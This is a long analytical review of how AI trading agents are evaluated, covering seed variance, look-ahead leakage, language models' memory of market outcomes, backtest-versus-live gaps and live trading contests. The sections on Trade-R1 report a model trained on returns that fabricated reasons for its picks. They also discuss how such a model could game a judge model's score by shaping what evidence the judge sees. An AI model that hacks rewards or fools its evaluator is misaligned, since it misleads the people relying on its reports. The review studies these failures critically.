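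The cryptocurrency study also has look-ahead leakage. Its agents sold everything whenever an index of market volatility passed 90.1. Gort and colleagues set this threshold at the index's average during the two crashes in the test period, an average nobody could have known in April 2022. Neither benchmark had such a rule, yet four of the five agents lost more than the equal-weight portfolio.

### Same settings, different seed

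Two agents with identical settings and data can turn out very differently if their random seeds differ. This also happens outside finance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a well-known 2018 study by Henderson and colleagues in which changing only the random seed produced learning curves that did not overlap.

*AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* (Li, Liu and Liu, 2026) reports a baseline whose results varied widely with the random seed. The baseline uses PPO to search for formulas that predict share returns, and they tested it on 91 days of 2026 data for the CSI 1000, an index of smaller Chinese companies. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.33 with one seed and −3.06 with another. The mean over three seeds was −0.76, with a standard deviation of 2.20. Their own system scored 1.87, but they ran it with only one seed, so the result could be due to luck.

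In *AlphaSAGE* (2025), on the other hand, the random seed hardly mattered. The PPO-based baseline, AlphaGen, had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.84 on the larger companies of the CSI 300, with a standard deviation of 0.13 over five seeds. The paper's new method scored 1.50, and the ranking of the methods was stable.

The length of the test probably explains part of the difference. A Sharpe ratio measured over 91 days has a standard error of about 1.7, or 2 if the 91 days include weekends. Three unrelated strategies of equal quality would show nearly as much spread as Li and colleagues found. But test length can't explain the AlphaGen runs' standard deviation of 0.13, because it would take more than 60 years of data for the Sharpe ratios of unrelated strategies to be that close. The AlphaGen runs must have made similar trades, so chance affected their results in mostly the same way.

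*EvolveTrade* (2026) shows how large this shared luck can be. It ran a simple language-model trader three times in each of several months. The average Sharpe ratio was 1.55 in January 2025, 5.88 in September, and −1.66 in another month, while the standard deviation between runs in the same month was never above 0.63. Repeating the test only in September would not have revealed how much the result depended on the month.

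Seeds still matter for comparing methods. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) trained a PPO portfolio agent with 21 seeds and tested whether it benefited from a language model's reading of the news. The average return over 2019 to 2023 was 195%, with a standard deviation of 44 points. Blanking out the language model's signals during the test reduced it to 191%, so the agent had made almost no use of them. With one seed for each version, two equally good agents could easily have differed by 50 points in either direction. (Buying and holding did better than the agent except in 2020 and 2021.)

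The ranking can also depend on the random seed. In single runs, *PPO-HRAP* (2026) ranked its own agent first for return and Sharpe ratio on funds that track the S&P 500, the Nasdaq 100 and the Dow. When it repeated the S&P 500 test with five seeds, a SAC agent had a higher average Sharpe ratio than its own agent. It did not repeat the other two tests, so those rankings could also change with more seeds.

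A large number of comparisons can overstate the evidence from a few seeds. *GIFT* (2026) reports that its method beat plain PPO in 65 of 90 comparisons. These come from 18 pairs of runs, each compared on five measures, several of which rise and fall together. The runs use only three seeds, and runs with different seeds traded through the same market periods.

A better design varies both the seed and the period. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) trained agents with five seeds on each of ten rolling five-year windows, validated them on the following year and tested them on the year after that. Its method was best or close to best in eight of the ten test years. *M3FT* (2026) used four seeds and six fixed test periods, chose checkpoints on validation data only, and averaged each seed's six results before calculating the spread across seeds. This avoids treating the 24 results as independent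 runs, but the spread still doesn't reflect how much the results depend on which six periods were tested.

### A language model trained on returns

Language models can also learn from trading returns, and researchers can check their written explanations as well as their profits. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to choose shares from daily news summaries. The training data covered the Chinese market from July 2024 to June 2025. The reward was the chosen shares' return over the next ten days, minus the market index's return and trading costs. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made it more likely to write answers like those with above-average rewards.

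One version trained on returns alone. Two others also used a consistency score from a second language model, the judge. The judge rates from 0 to 1 whether the news supports the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the news supports the decision. The consistency score s is the average of the three. With r for the return, the two rewards are:

- fixed bonus: r + 2s
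- scaled reward: r(0.5 + s) for a gain, and r(2 − s) for a loss

Under the scaled reward, a 4% gain counts as 6% if the reasoning is perfect and 2% if it is worthless. A 4% loss counts as a 4% loss with perfect reasoning and an 8% loss with worthless reasoning.

*Trading-R1* (2025) rewarded more than profit before *Trade-R1* did, giving its model credit for structure and evidence as well as for the decision.

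Sun and colleagues tested all versions on the period from July to October 2025, which they chose because it falls after the model's knowledge cutoff. No version was trained on American data. The figures for the four models are averages over five seeds.

| Version | Return, China | Consistency, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US | Consistency, US | Hallucination rate, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
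| Untrained | 32.6% | 0.90 | 1.9% | 16.9% | 0.77 | 6.9% |
| Returns only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 22.5% | 12.6% | 0.66 | 14.1% |
| Fixed bonus | 39.4% | 0.96 | 0.4% | 11.4% | 0.76 | 9.2% |
| Scaled reward | 37.8% | 0.97 | 0.1% | 15.3% | 0.78 | 8.0% |
| Market index | 17.9% | – | – | 10.4% | – | – |

Training on returns alone damaged the reasoning. In the Chinese test, it halved the consistency score and raised the hallucination rate from 2% to 23%. Adding the judge reversed the damage.

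The effect on profit is much less clear. In China, the model trained on the scaled reward earned almost exactly as much as the one trained on returns alone. In the US it earned 2.7 points more, but its results had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across seeds, and the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors. In the US, the untrained model also beat every trained version. The market index had a higher Sharpe ratio than all four models in both countries, so their extra return came with considerable extra risk.

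### Reward hacking or overfitting?

Sun and colleagues argue that a model trained only on returns memorizes past winners and makes up reasons for buying them, which they call reward hacking. Whether the term fits depends on what the designer wanted. If the only aim is future profit, memorizing past winners is backtest overfitting, because the reward accurately reflects past gains that may not recur. If the designer also wanted decisions based on the news, a model that ignores the news and still receives the full reward is hacking it, even if its picks keep making money.

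In China, the model's picks kept making money in months it had not trained on, so reward hacking is the better description there. In the US, the model did about four points worse when trained on returns alone, which looks more like overfitting to the Chinese market.

The evidence for memorization is indirect, however. A low consistency score shows that the model's stated reasons don't match its picks, but not where the picks came from. A more direct test would be to give the model news from a different day. If it still chose mostly the same shares, it probably wasn't using the news.

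### Gaming the judge

An agent might also exploit a judge's score when it is used as a reward. Sun and colleagues found a possible case when they tried the simplest combination, r × s. Under this formula, a losing pick brings no penalty if its reasoning is worthless, so the model benefits from reasoning badly about losing picks. Its consistency score was 0.71 on winning picks and 0.58 on losing ones, which they interpret as the model evading the penalty. But the model doesn't know in advance which picks will lose, and the same gap would appear without any evasion if badly supported picks lose more often. Comparing the untrained model's scores on winning and losing picks would help distinguish these explanations.

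The fixed bonus and the scaled reward don't have this loophole, because a higher score never lowers the reward. But training then raises the score by any means that works, which could be better reasoning or just wording that the judge scores highly.

One weak point is the way the judge gets its evidence. The full news summary runs to about 30,000 tokens (word fragments), so the system first picks out passages that mention the chosen shares and most resemble the model's answer. If the model repeats the good news about a company and leaves out the bad, the judge may therefore receive mostly good news. When Sun and colleagues gave the judge the full text during training, the resulting model returned 26.5% in the Chinese test, less than the untrained model. They attribute this to the judge's difficulty with long texts, which may well be right, but the results then depend heavily on how the judge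 gets its evidence.

Other models' scores are also odd. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 in the Chinese test, while two much larger models, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.54 and 0.58. The judge may give more credit for staying close to the supplied text than for good analysis.

*Trade-R1* gives an example of thin reasoning. The model was prompted to find struggling companies with new managers. It wrote repeatedly that the news didn't mention any new managers, then recommended five companies with good results or forecasts on the theory that new management might explain them.

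Sun and colleagues stopped training at a fixed step because of cost, and they leave open whether longer training would teach the model to trick the judge. A good test would be to continue training while a second judge, or a person with the complete news, scores the same answers. If the first judge's scores kept rising while the other scores fell, the model would be learning to raise the first judge's scores without improving its answers.

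## Tests for information from the future

Look-ahead leakage can come from an error in the data or, if the agent is a language model, from its training text.

### Leaks in the data

The most direct leak is a timing error. Suppose each row holds one day's return and a signal computed from prices up to that day's close. The program should apply Monday's signal to Tuesday's return. If it applies the signal to Monday's return, the agent trades before Monday's price move with knowledge of Monday's closing price. In a milder version, the program fills the order at the same closing price used to compute the signal, which also lets the agent profit from bid-ask bounce.

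A second leak comes from normalization. Neural networks learn better when their inputs have similar sizes, so researchers usually subtract each input's average and divide by its standard deviation. If they compute the average over the whole sample, every scaled price contains information about later prices.

For example, suppose a share starts at 100 and a fair coin decides whether it rises or falls by 1 on each of two days. The agent holds one share when the price is below the average of all three prices, and sells one short when it is above. If the prices are 100, 101 and 100, the average is 100.33, so the agent buys at 100, sells short at 101 and gains 2. If they are 100, 101 and 102, it gains 1 on the first day and then holds no position, because 101 is the average. The gains are the same on the two paths that start with a fall. The agent makes money on all four paths, 1.5 on average,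 even though the coin is fair, because the average includes future prices. In a long sample the gain per day is much smaller, because each price has less influence on the average.

Revised accounts cause a third leak. A company might report a profit of $100 million in February and correct it to $60 million in November. If the database keeps only the corrected figure and lists it under February, a simulated agent can avoid the company's shares nine months before real investors had a reason to. A point-in-time database prevents this by storing every version of a figure with the date it appeared.

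The fourth leak is an asset list chosen with hindsight, which produces survivorship bias. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tested language-model traders on Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon from 2010 to 2020. They wanted companies that the models would know well, but their figures also show how much hindsight can inflate returns. An investor who put $100,000 into each stock and held it would have ended with an average of $1.7 million per stock, but nobody in 2010 knew to pick those five.

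Comparing the agent with buying and holding the same five shares makes the score fairer, but it doesn't correct what the agent learns. Suppose 100 shares have just halved in price. Seventy of them then gain 40%, and the other thirty go bankrupt. Buying all of them loses 2% on average. If the training data contains only the survivors, the same trade earns 40%, and the agent learns to buy after every crash.

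Researchers can catch the timing and normalization errors by recomputing each decision's inputs from a copy of the data that ends at the moment of the decision. Any input that changes was computed using later data. This check misses revised accounts and lists compiled in hindsight, because those errors are already in the raw data.

### What a small leak is worth

Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 1%, and a leaked input predicts the direction of the next day's move with 55% accuracy. If returns follow a normal distribution, the average size of a daily move is 0.80%. The agent gains that amount on 55% of days and loses it on 45%, so it earns 0.10 × 0.80%, or 0.08% a day, which is about 20% a year before costs. The Sharpe ratio is 0.08 × √252, or about 1.3.

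If the predicted direction is random from day to day, the agent reverses its whole position every second day on average, and so trades an amount equal to its position per day. A trading cost of 8 basis points per dollar traded would then cancel these profits.

A leak of this size is easy to create by accident. In a market where prices move at random, a trend signal that adds up the last 41 daily returns can't predict the next one. But with the timing error above, the sum includes the return the agent is about to earn, so its sign matches the direction of that return 55% of the time. The profit is about 0.125% a day, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.0. This is higher than in the first example because large moves affect the sum more, so the signal is right more often on days with large moves.

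A perfect leak of future information would give a Sharpe ratio of about 21, and most researchers would look for a bug, but a leak that gave a ratio of 1.3 would look like modest skill.

An agent trained to maximize profit will rely on the leaked input because doing so earns more in the simulator. Suppose the agent also has a legitimate signal with 51% accuracy, worth 0.016% a day, and always bets the same amount. The choice of signal matters only when the two disagree, and then following the leaked one earns more. The best policy in the simulator therefore ignores the legitimate signal. In live trading, the leaked input no longer predicts anything, so the agent earns nothing, even though the legitimate signal could have earned a little.

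### A model that remembers the market

A language model can bring future information into a backtest even if every data table is correct. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave the open model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date 29 July 2020. The model assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up". If this model is given the Kodak headline in a backtest and answers "good news", the answer may come from the headline or from training data about what happened next.

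Other tests measure how accurately a model recalls exact figures. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) describes work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which GPT-4o recalled S&P 500 closing values with an error below 1% for dates in its training period. The errors were far larger for dates after the model's cutoff, when its training text ends.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) uses 2,000 questions about prices, trends and market reactions between January 2022 and June 2023. Three leading models averaged 85% on prices and 93% on the effects of events. Some questions give partial credit, and the quiz has no questions from after the cutoff for comparison, but guessing can't explain an 85% score on closing prices.

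A model can remember an outcome without using it in a forecast, so Gao and colleagues test for both recall and use. To test recall, they ask the model whether a share went up or down on a given date, and tell it to answer "unknown" if it doesn't remember. Their recall score L is the probability the model assigns to "up" plus the probability it assigns to "down". L is near 1 when the model commits to a direction and near 0 when it abstains.

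They then had the model label 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1). With S for this label, they estimated how the next day's return depends on

φS + ηL + δ(S × L)

plus a separate constant for each company and each date. A positive δ means that the labels predict returns better when the model recalls the date.

The estimates were 0.141 for φ and 0.162 for δ. Moving from a neutral to a good label therefore predicts a return 0.14 percentage points higher when L is 0, and 0.30 points higher when L is 1. Without the recall terms, the estimated average effect was 0.21 points. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that about a third of the labels' predictive power came from memory.

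The recalled direction also predicted returns without any headline, but only in the half of the sample with higher recall scores. This is good evidence that the model remembers real outcomes. The evidence that memory improved the headline labels is weaker, because recall was highest in 2020, when share prices moved unusually far. A correct reading of the news earns more on days with large moves, whether or not the model remembers them. One way to test this would be to score the same headlines with a model trained only on earlier text. If its labels also worked better on those days, memory would not be the explanation.

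For headlines from 2024, after the model's cutoff, the recall score L was below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries. Gao and colleagues report that δ was no longer significant, but there was little chance of measuring δ because L barely varied. The drop in L is more informative than the loss of significance.

In a second test, the model read earnings calls and predicted company investment two quarters ahead. A one-standard-deviation rise in recall strengthened the predictions by 12%, compared with 32% for headlines.

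These tests use off-the-shelf models. Training a language model to maximize profit over months that its pretraining text already covers rewards every profitable use of its memory. I expect such training to make the model rely more on memory, even if it learns no new facts.

### Returns after the cutoff

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o and compared their results before and after the model's October 2023 training cutoff. The agents traded shares in the Nasdaq 100 for six months in 2021 and for the last six months of 2024. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in both periods. From the first period to the second, the agents' total returns fell by 50% to 72% and their Sharpe ratios by 51% to 62%.

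The paper's own results don't support its claim that almost every published agent fails to beat a random baseline after the cutoff. In a later test from July 2024 to June 2025, TradingAgents, one of the five agents, beat buying and holding on all six assets.

The comparison of 2021 with 2024 also uses only two periods. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, and all five agents traded in the same market.

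Benhenda's *Look-Ahead-Bench* adds controls. It uses an open-source trading system in which several language-model agents analyse a company and another sets the portfolio. Once a month, the system divided its money among Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. Buying and holding these shares returned about 25% in each of the two test periods, April to September 2021 and July to December 2024. The table shows each trader's return minus the buy-and-hold return, in percentage points.

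| Trader | 2021 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.3 | 4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Small | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Pitinf-Medium | 2.4 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Pitinf-Large | 6.0 | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Momentum rule | 8.0 | 5.8 | −2.2 |
| Mean-reversion rule | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Moving-average rule | −27.8 | −17.8 | 9.9 |
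| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The Pitinf models are commercial models with an effective cutoff of January 2020, so both periods were new to them. They lost no points, while the three standard models lost 15 to 22, which fits the memory explanation.

But the random trader lost 10 points even though it had memorized nothing, so luck or the market can cause a change of that size. The standard models lost more than any of the simple strategies, but each made only about six portfolio decisions per period. Pitinf-Small also stayed so close to a buy-and-hold strategy that it had no advantage to lose.

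Benhenda concludes that larger standard models do worse on new data because they rely more on memory. But the larger of the two Llama models did better in 2024 and lost less, which contradicts this conclusion.

### Lost memory or a changed market

Returns may fall after the cutoff for at least two reasons: the model's training data doesn't include the outcome, or the market has changed in a way that would also have hurt a trader who never knew outcomes in advance. Choosing two periods with similar market returns doesn't rule out the second reason, because a strategy's profit also depends on which shares rose, how far they moved, and how quickly other traders reacted to the news.

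Gao and colleagues' results show that simply comparing forecasts before and after the cutoff can be misleading. The headline labels' effect on next-day returns was 0.21 percentage points before the cutoff and 0.44 after it. This increase probably came from a difference in the news or the market in 2024 that was large enough to hide any loss from missing memory, rather than from memory making forecasts worse.

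A better design keeps the test period fixed and varies the cutoff date of the model's training data. For *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small language models from scratch, each on web text collected up to a different year from 2013 to 2024. They scored about 61,000 headlines from 2014 to 2024 twice. In the leak-free test, they scored each year's headlines with the model whose text ended the year before. In the leaky test, they scored all the headlines with the 2024 model.

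The portfolio without leakage had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20, and the one with leakage had a ratio of 3.65. Both hold good-news shares and short bad-news shares, apparently without trading costs, which helps explain the high ratios. A label one standard deviation better was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher without leakage and 33.0 higher with it. For a separate family of dated models with four billion parameters, the figures were 29.6 and 32.7. The gains from leakage are modest, although larger models may memorize more.

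Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, which is easy to misread. They predict returns from the honest label and from the difference between the leaky and honest labels:

β₁ × honest + β₂ × (leaky − honest)

This equals (β₁ − β₂) × honest + β₂ × leaky, so β₂ measures whether the later model's label adds anything to the earlier one's. A second model's label usually adds something, because even two models with no knowledge of the future would produce a positive β₂ if they made different mistakes in reading headlines. A fair control would compare two models that were both trained before the news, for example one and two years earlier, and attribute to memory only the amount by which the original β₂ exceeds the control's.

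He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, found an even smaller effect. Their ChronoBERT models, also trained only on text up to a given year, produced a Sharpe ratio of 4.80 on news from 2008 to July 2023. Llama 3.1, which is more than fifty times larger and has a training cutoff of December 2023, produced 4.90, a difference that was not statistically significant. Newer and older ChronoBERT models also gave similar results on the same news.

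This is consistent with the evidence that models recall outcomes. In He and colleagues' test, the language model only turns headlines into lists of numbers, and a separate regression, fitted on earlier months, uses them to predict returns. The regression can't easily use what the model remembers about later events. When an agent prompts a large model directly about whether to buy Kodak in July 2020, the model's memory is much more likely to affect the trade.

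Another way to keep the market fixed is to deliberately train a model on the test period. Li, Zeng and colleagues trained two small models on financial data for the thirty Dow Jones companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on January to June 2022. After training, accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On unseen data, their accuracy fell by about a fifth. The test months were the same before and after training, so a changed market can't explain the rise.

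The researchers also removed important news from the agents' inputs, replaced prices with random walks and altered company figures, but 69% to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. They interpret this as recall. However, if an agent always predicted a rise, 100% of its predictions would stay the same even if it remembered nothing. Repeating the test on dates after the cutoff would help distinguish recall from a fixed tendency to make the same prediction.

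### Hiding names and subtracting memories

The simplest remedy is to remove company names and other identifying details from the news. Glasserman and Lin tried this with GPT-3.5 in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023). Returns in the training period improved, although losing the benefit of memory should have lowered them. They conclude that the model's general associations with a company also interfere with its reading of the news, and that this interference reduced returns more than memory raised them.

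Hiding names can also remove information that an honest trader would use. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues point out that the same announcement can be bad news from a retailer close to bankruptcy and good news from a profitable technology company. A change in returns after anonymization therefore combines the effects of lost memory, less distraction and lost context without separating them. Even with names hidden, a model may recognize the company from the rest of the text.

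Li, Wang and Ma leave the names in and try to subtract the memory. Before a language model chooses its next word, it gives every possible word a score. Their method, FinCAD, computes these scores twice. The first set uses the full market data, and the second uses only the company, the date and an instruction to recall the past. The adjusted score is

(1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

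Suppose the model scores "buy" at 2 and "sell" at 1 with the data, which gives "buy" a probability of 73%. From memory, it scores "buy" at 3 and "sell" at 0. With α at 0.5, both adjusted scores are 1.5, so the preference disappears. FinCAD uses a larger α when the model's confidence from memory is unusually high for that date compared with other dates for the same company.

In the test on five famous shares from 2010 to 2020, the method cut the final portfolio value by an average of 45% for Qwen2.5-14B and 19% for Phi-4. In 2025, after both models' cutoffs, Phi-4's results did not change and Qwen's rose by 2%.

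However, the cuts may not measure false profit. Before the correction, Qwen earned less than buying and holding on all five shares. With Nvidia, it ended with $1.09 million, compared with $1.38 million for holding the share. FinCAD reduced Qwen's total to $237,000. Because these shares rose so much, any change that made the agent buy less would also have reduced its profit. Li, Wang and Ma caution against treating the corrections as exact estimates of contamination.

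A more useful test is whether the corrected backtest helps to choose a model. They ranked eleven models by Sharpe ratio on a fund that tracks the S&P 500, once for 2010 to 2020 and once for 2025. Here is the average rank correlation between the two periods over all groups of seven models:

| Method applied to 2010–2020 | Rank correlation with 2025 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.78 |
| Hidden names | 0.55 |
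| Stronger instruction not to use future knowledge | 0.48 |
| FinCAD | 0.85 |

FinCAD's improvement is small and disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is left out. The other two remedies made the rankings less useful, a good reason not to rely on an instruction in the prompt. FinCAD can also damage general ability; one of the five models tested on other tasks lost 21 percentage points on a set of school mathematics problems.

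Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, use two small models to adjust a large one. They train one small model on the knowledge to forget and the other on the knowledge to keep, then shift the large model's scores by the difference between the small models' scores. The method made Gemma 3, an open model from Google, much less likely to name company takeovers it had memorized. It also changed the model's choice of airline shares, but they did not measure its effect on backtest returns.

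### Models with a fixed date, and tests after it

Training a model only on text from before a cutoff date keeps it from memorizing later events, provided the dates are right. Yan and colleagues dated each web page by when a program collected it, because the page may have been edited after its stated date. They also had to keep future knowledge out of the examples that teach the model to follow instructions, because a modern language model wrote them. A program rejected any example that contained words from outside the source document, apart from simple connecting words.

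The twelve dated models are less capable than the models in current trading agents. Each took about 2,000 GPU-hours to train and has 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than current agents' models have. A backtest with a small dated model can show that a strategy works without memory of later events, but it provides little evidence of how well a larger model would carry out the strategy.

The alternative is to test the full-size model only on data from after its training cutoff. This rules out memory of the outcomes but leaves little data. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years of data before its expected result is two standard errors above zero, and developers replace their models much sooner.

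The cutoff must also cover everything the agent learned from, including later fine-tuning and any training on returns. In *Look-Ahead-Bench*, DeepSeek 3.2 has a stated cutoff of July 2024, but the period meant to be new to it starts that same month.

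## Backtests compared with live results, and audits of published studies

The simplest way to check a backtest is to compare it with what the strategy earns afterwards. If the strategy earns less than it did in the backtest, the cause could be a simulator error, leaked information, the selection of a strategy that did well by chance, or a change in the market. Telling these apart usually takes further work.

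### Three large groups of strategies

Quantopian was a website where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. *All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with at least six months of later performance. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later results, a correlation below 0.16. Volatility, the largest fall from a peak, and whether the algorithm hedged its risks predicted later results better.

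Some of this weakness is noise. Suppose the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, and each algorithm had a five-year backtest and six months of later data. Even without overfitting, the backtest would explain only about 6% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios, because six months is so short.

More tellingly, algorithms whose developers had run more backtests fell further short of their backtested results. Missing trading costs are unlikely to explain the shortfall, because Quantopian's simulator produced both the early and the late results, and an error in its costs would inflate both. Competition is also unlikely to explain it, since most of the algorithms were private. The remaining explanations are overfitting and changes in the market.

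Wiecki and colleagues also trained a machine-learning model on many features of the backtests, and it explained 17% of the variation among algorithms it was not trained on. This is a much better result, but those algorithms probably traded through much the same months as the ones in the training set, so the model may have learned which kinds of strategy suited the market in that period.

Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) compared backtests with live results for 215 "alternative beta" strategies, which investment banks sell as rule-based ways to earn returns from known sources, such as price trends. They asked whether good performance lasts and whether complexity makes overfitting worse, among other questions listed in Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018). The median drop in the Sharpe ratio from backtest to live performance was 73%. The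 drop was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest.

The effect of complexity suggests overfitting, because a rule with more settings gives its designer more versions to choose from. But complex strategies may also trade more and cost more, and when a bank sells one strategy to many clients, they all make the same trades. The 73% reflects all of these effects, so it doesn't measure overfitting alone.

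To separate overfitting from competition, McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 characteristics that academic papers had claimed predict share returns. They measured each predictor's returns over the years the original paper studied, the years between that sample and publication, and the years after publication. Compared with the original sample, returns were on average 26% lower before publication and 58% lower after it.

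Few investors knew about a predictor between the end of the study's sample and its publication, so competition can explain little of the 26% drop in returns during that period. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the effect of overfitting because some investors read working papers before publication. They attribute the further 32-point drop after publication to investors who learned about the predictor from the paper and traded on it.

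These returns are before trading costs, so missing costs can't explain the drop. Returns were higher for predictors concentrated in illiquid and risky shares, where trading is expensive and fewer competitors trade. Part of the surviving 42 may therefore be impossible to collect after trading costs.

The 26% fall in average returns isn't comparable to the banks' 73% fall in Sharpe ratios, because the measures differ and because banks choose their products partly for how well the backtests will sell. An agent with thousands of adjustable parameters has more freedom to overfit than any of the strategies in these samples, but nobody seems to have measured the gap between backtest and live results for a similarly large group of trained agents.

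### Contests between AI traders

Most of the live evidence on AI traders comes from public contests. These contests usually have no backtest to compare with, so they can show how an agent did but not how much a simulator overstated its performance.

The best known is Alpha Arena, run by a company called Nof1. From 18 October 2025 six language models traded six cryptocurrencies for 17 days, with $10,000 each. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* says that the company used the models as they came, with no training for the task. ForkLog gives these final balances:

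| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | 22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the six accounts lost 29.5% of their money. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%, which doesn't quite match the other report. Qwen3 Max was also the only model that Nof1 did not run with reasoning on at its highest setting, but the next round's results are a reason not to read much into this. According to ForkLog, Grok 4.2 won that round with a 12% return, GPT 5.1 came second and Gemini 3 third. These are newer versions of the three models that had finished at the bottom. By 8 December, with trading still going on, only Grok 4.2 was in profit.

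*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models over 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The models received live prices and news but traded with simulated money. They managed one portfolio of cash and shares in up to 15 large American companies, and another of bets on ten questions on Polymarket, a website where people trade on the outcome of events.

All 21 models made money trading shares, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3% and an average of 3.6%. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, and the average return was −22%. GPT-4.1 ranked first in shares but lost 34% on Polymarket. Yu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's Sharpe ratios in the two markets.

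The share results also leave out fees and spreads, which LiveTradeBench does not charge, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*. Testing on live prices removes the problem of leaked prices but does not account for these trading costs.

Yu and colleagues tested whether the models were only guessing. They recalculated the returns as if each model had held the portfolio it chose some days earlier, reasoning that a delay should reduce returns only if the decisions contained timely information. In shares, a two-day delay raised the return by a negligible 0.03%. Longer delays gave lower returns, but the published formula also drops days from both ends of the test. A 16-day delay leaves only 18 of the 50 days, so in a rising market even a portfolio that never changed would show a lower return.

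When models trade with real money, their orders can go unfilled. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, another exchange for bets on events, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. A version of Grok lost 20% over 424 trades, and GLM-4.7 lost 16% over 361. The exchange often rejected the models' orders because nobody would take the other side at that price. Four newer models then traded for three days with simulated money, and all their orders went through, so their results can't be compared fairly with those of the first six.

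The largest live record is in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), which describes 3,505 accounts that users funded with their own cryptocurrency in February and March 2026. For 21 days, copies of one model, Qwen3-235B, traded twelve joke currencies under their users' instructions, with 7.5 million calls to the model in total. The record is rich in detail about the agents' behaviour, but it provides much less evidence about their skill than 3,505 independent tests would, because every account used the same model to trade the same twelve currencies over the same three weeks.

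### How long a live test has to run

To tell a true Sharpe ratio S from zero, a test of y years must be long enough for S to stand well above the standard error of 1/√y. With the usual 5% threshold, counting only good results as evidence of skill, the measured ratio must exceed 1.645/√y. A strategy has an 80% chance of passing when its true ratio is 0.842 standard errors above that threshold, which gives

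years needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² / S² = 6.2 / S²

| True Sharpe ratio | Years for a 50% chance of passing | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

So telling a Sharpe ratio of 1 from 0 takes about six years, and that assumes a single agent chosen in advance. The contests lasted weeks:

| Test | Length | Standard error of the Sharpe ratio | True ratio needed for an 80% chance |
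|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| The 3,505 accounts | 21 days | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| LiveTradeBench, shares | 50 trading days | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Prediction Arena | 57 days | 2.5 | 6.3 |

Frequent trading doesn't make such short tests reliable. The models in Alpha Arena could act every three minutes, as magnusross explains in *Zero alpha*. That allowed over 8,000 decisions each, but all of them fell within the same 17 days of price moves. If all six models had no skill and their results were independent, the best would still have shown an annualized Sharpe ratio of around 6 on average.

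The differences between the LiveTradeBench models could also be luck. Their Sharpe ratios in shares had a standard deviation of 0.63, far below the standard error of 2.2, because the models all held the same few shares. If their daily returns had a correlation of 0.92 with each other, 21 equally good models would show this much spread. Yu and colleagues found almost no relationship between the models' returns and their scores on LMArena, a general ranking of chatbots, and concluded that general ability doesn't carry over to trading. That may be true, but returns this noisy would also hide a real relationship.

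Comparing an agent with a correlated benchmark takes less data, because the luck they share cancels out. If the correlation is 0.9, it takes about 15 months to detect a lead of 1 in the Sharpe ratio with 80% probability. A lead of 0.3, which most fund managers would still value, takes almost 14 years.

Short contests are better at showing an agent's trading costs than its skill, because costs reduce the account immediately, while a small edge takes years to distinguish from noise. An agent that trades ten times its capital each day at a cost of 5 basis points loses 0.5% a day to costs, or about 8% in 17 days, whatever the market does.

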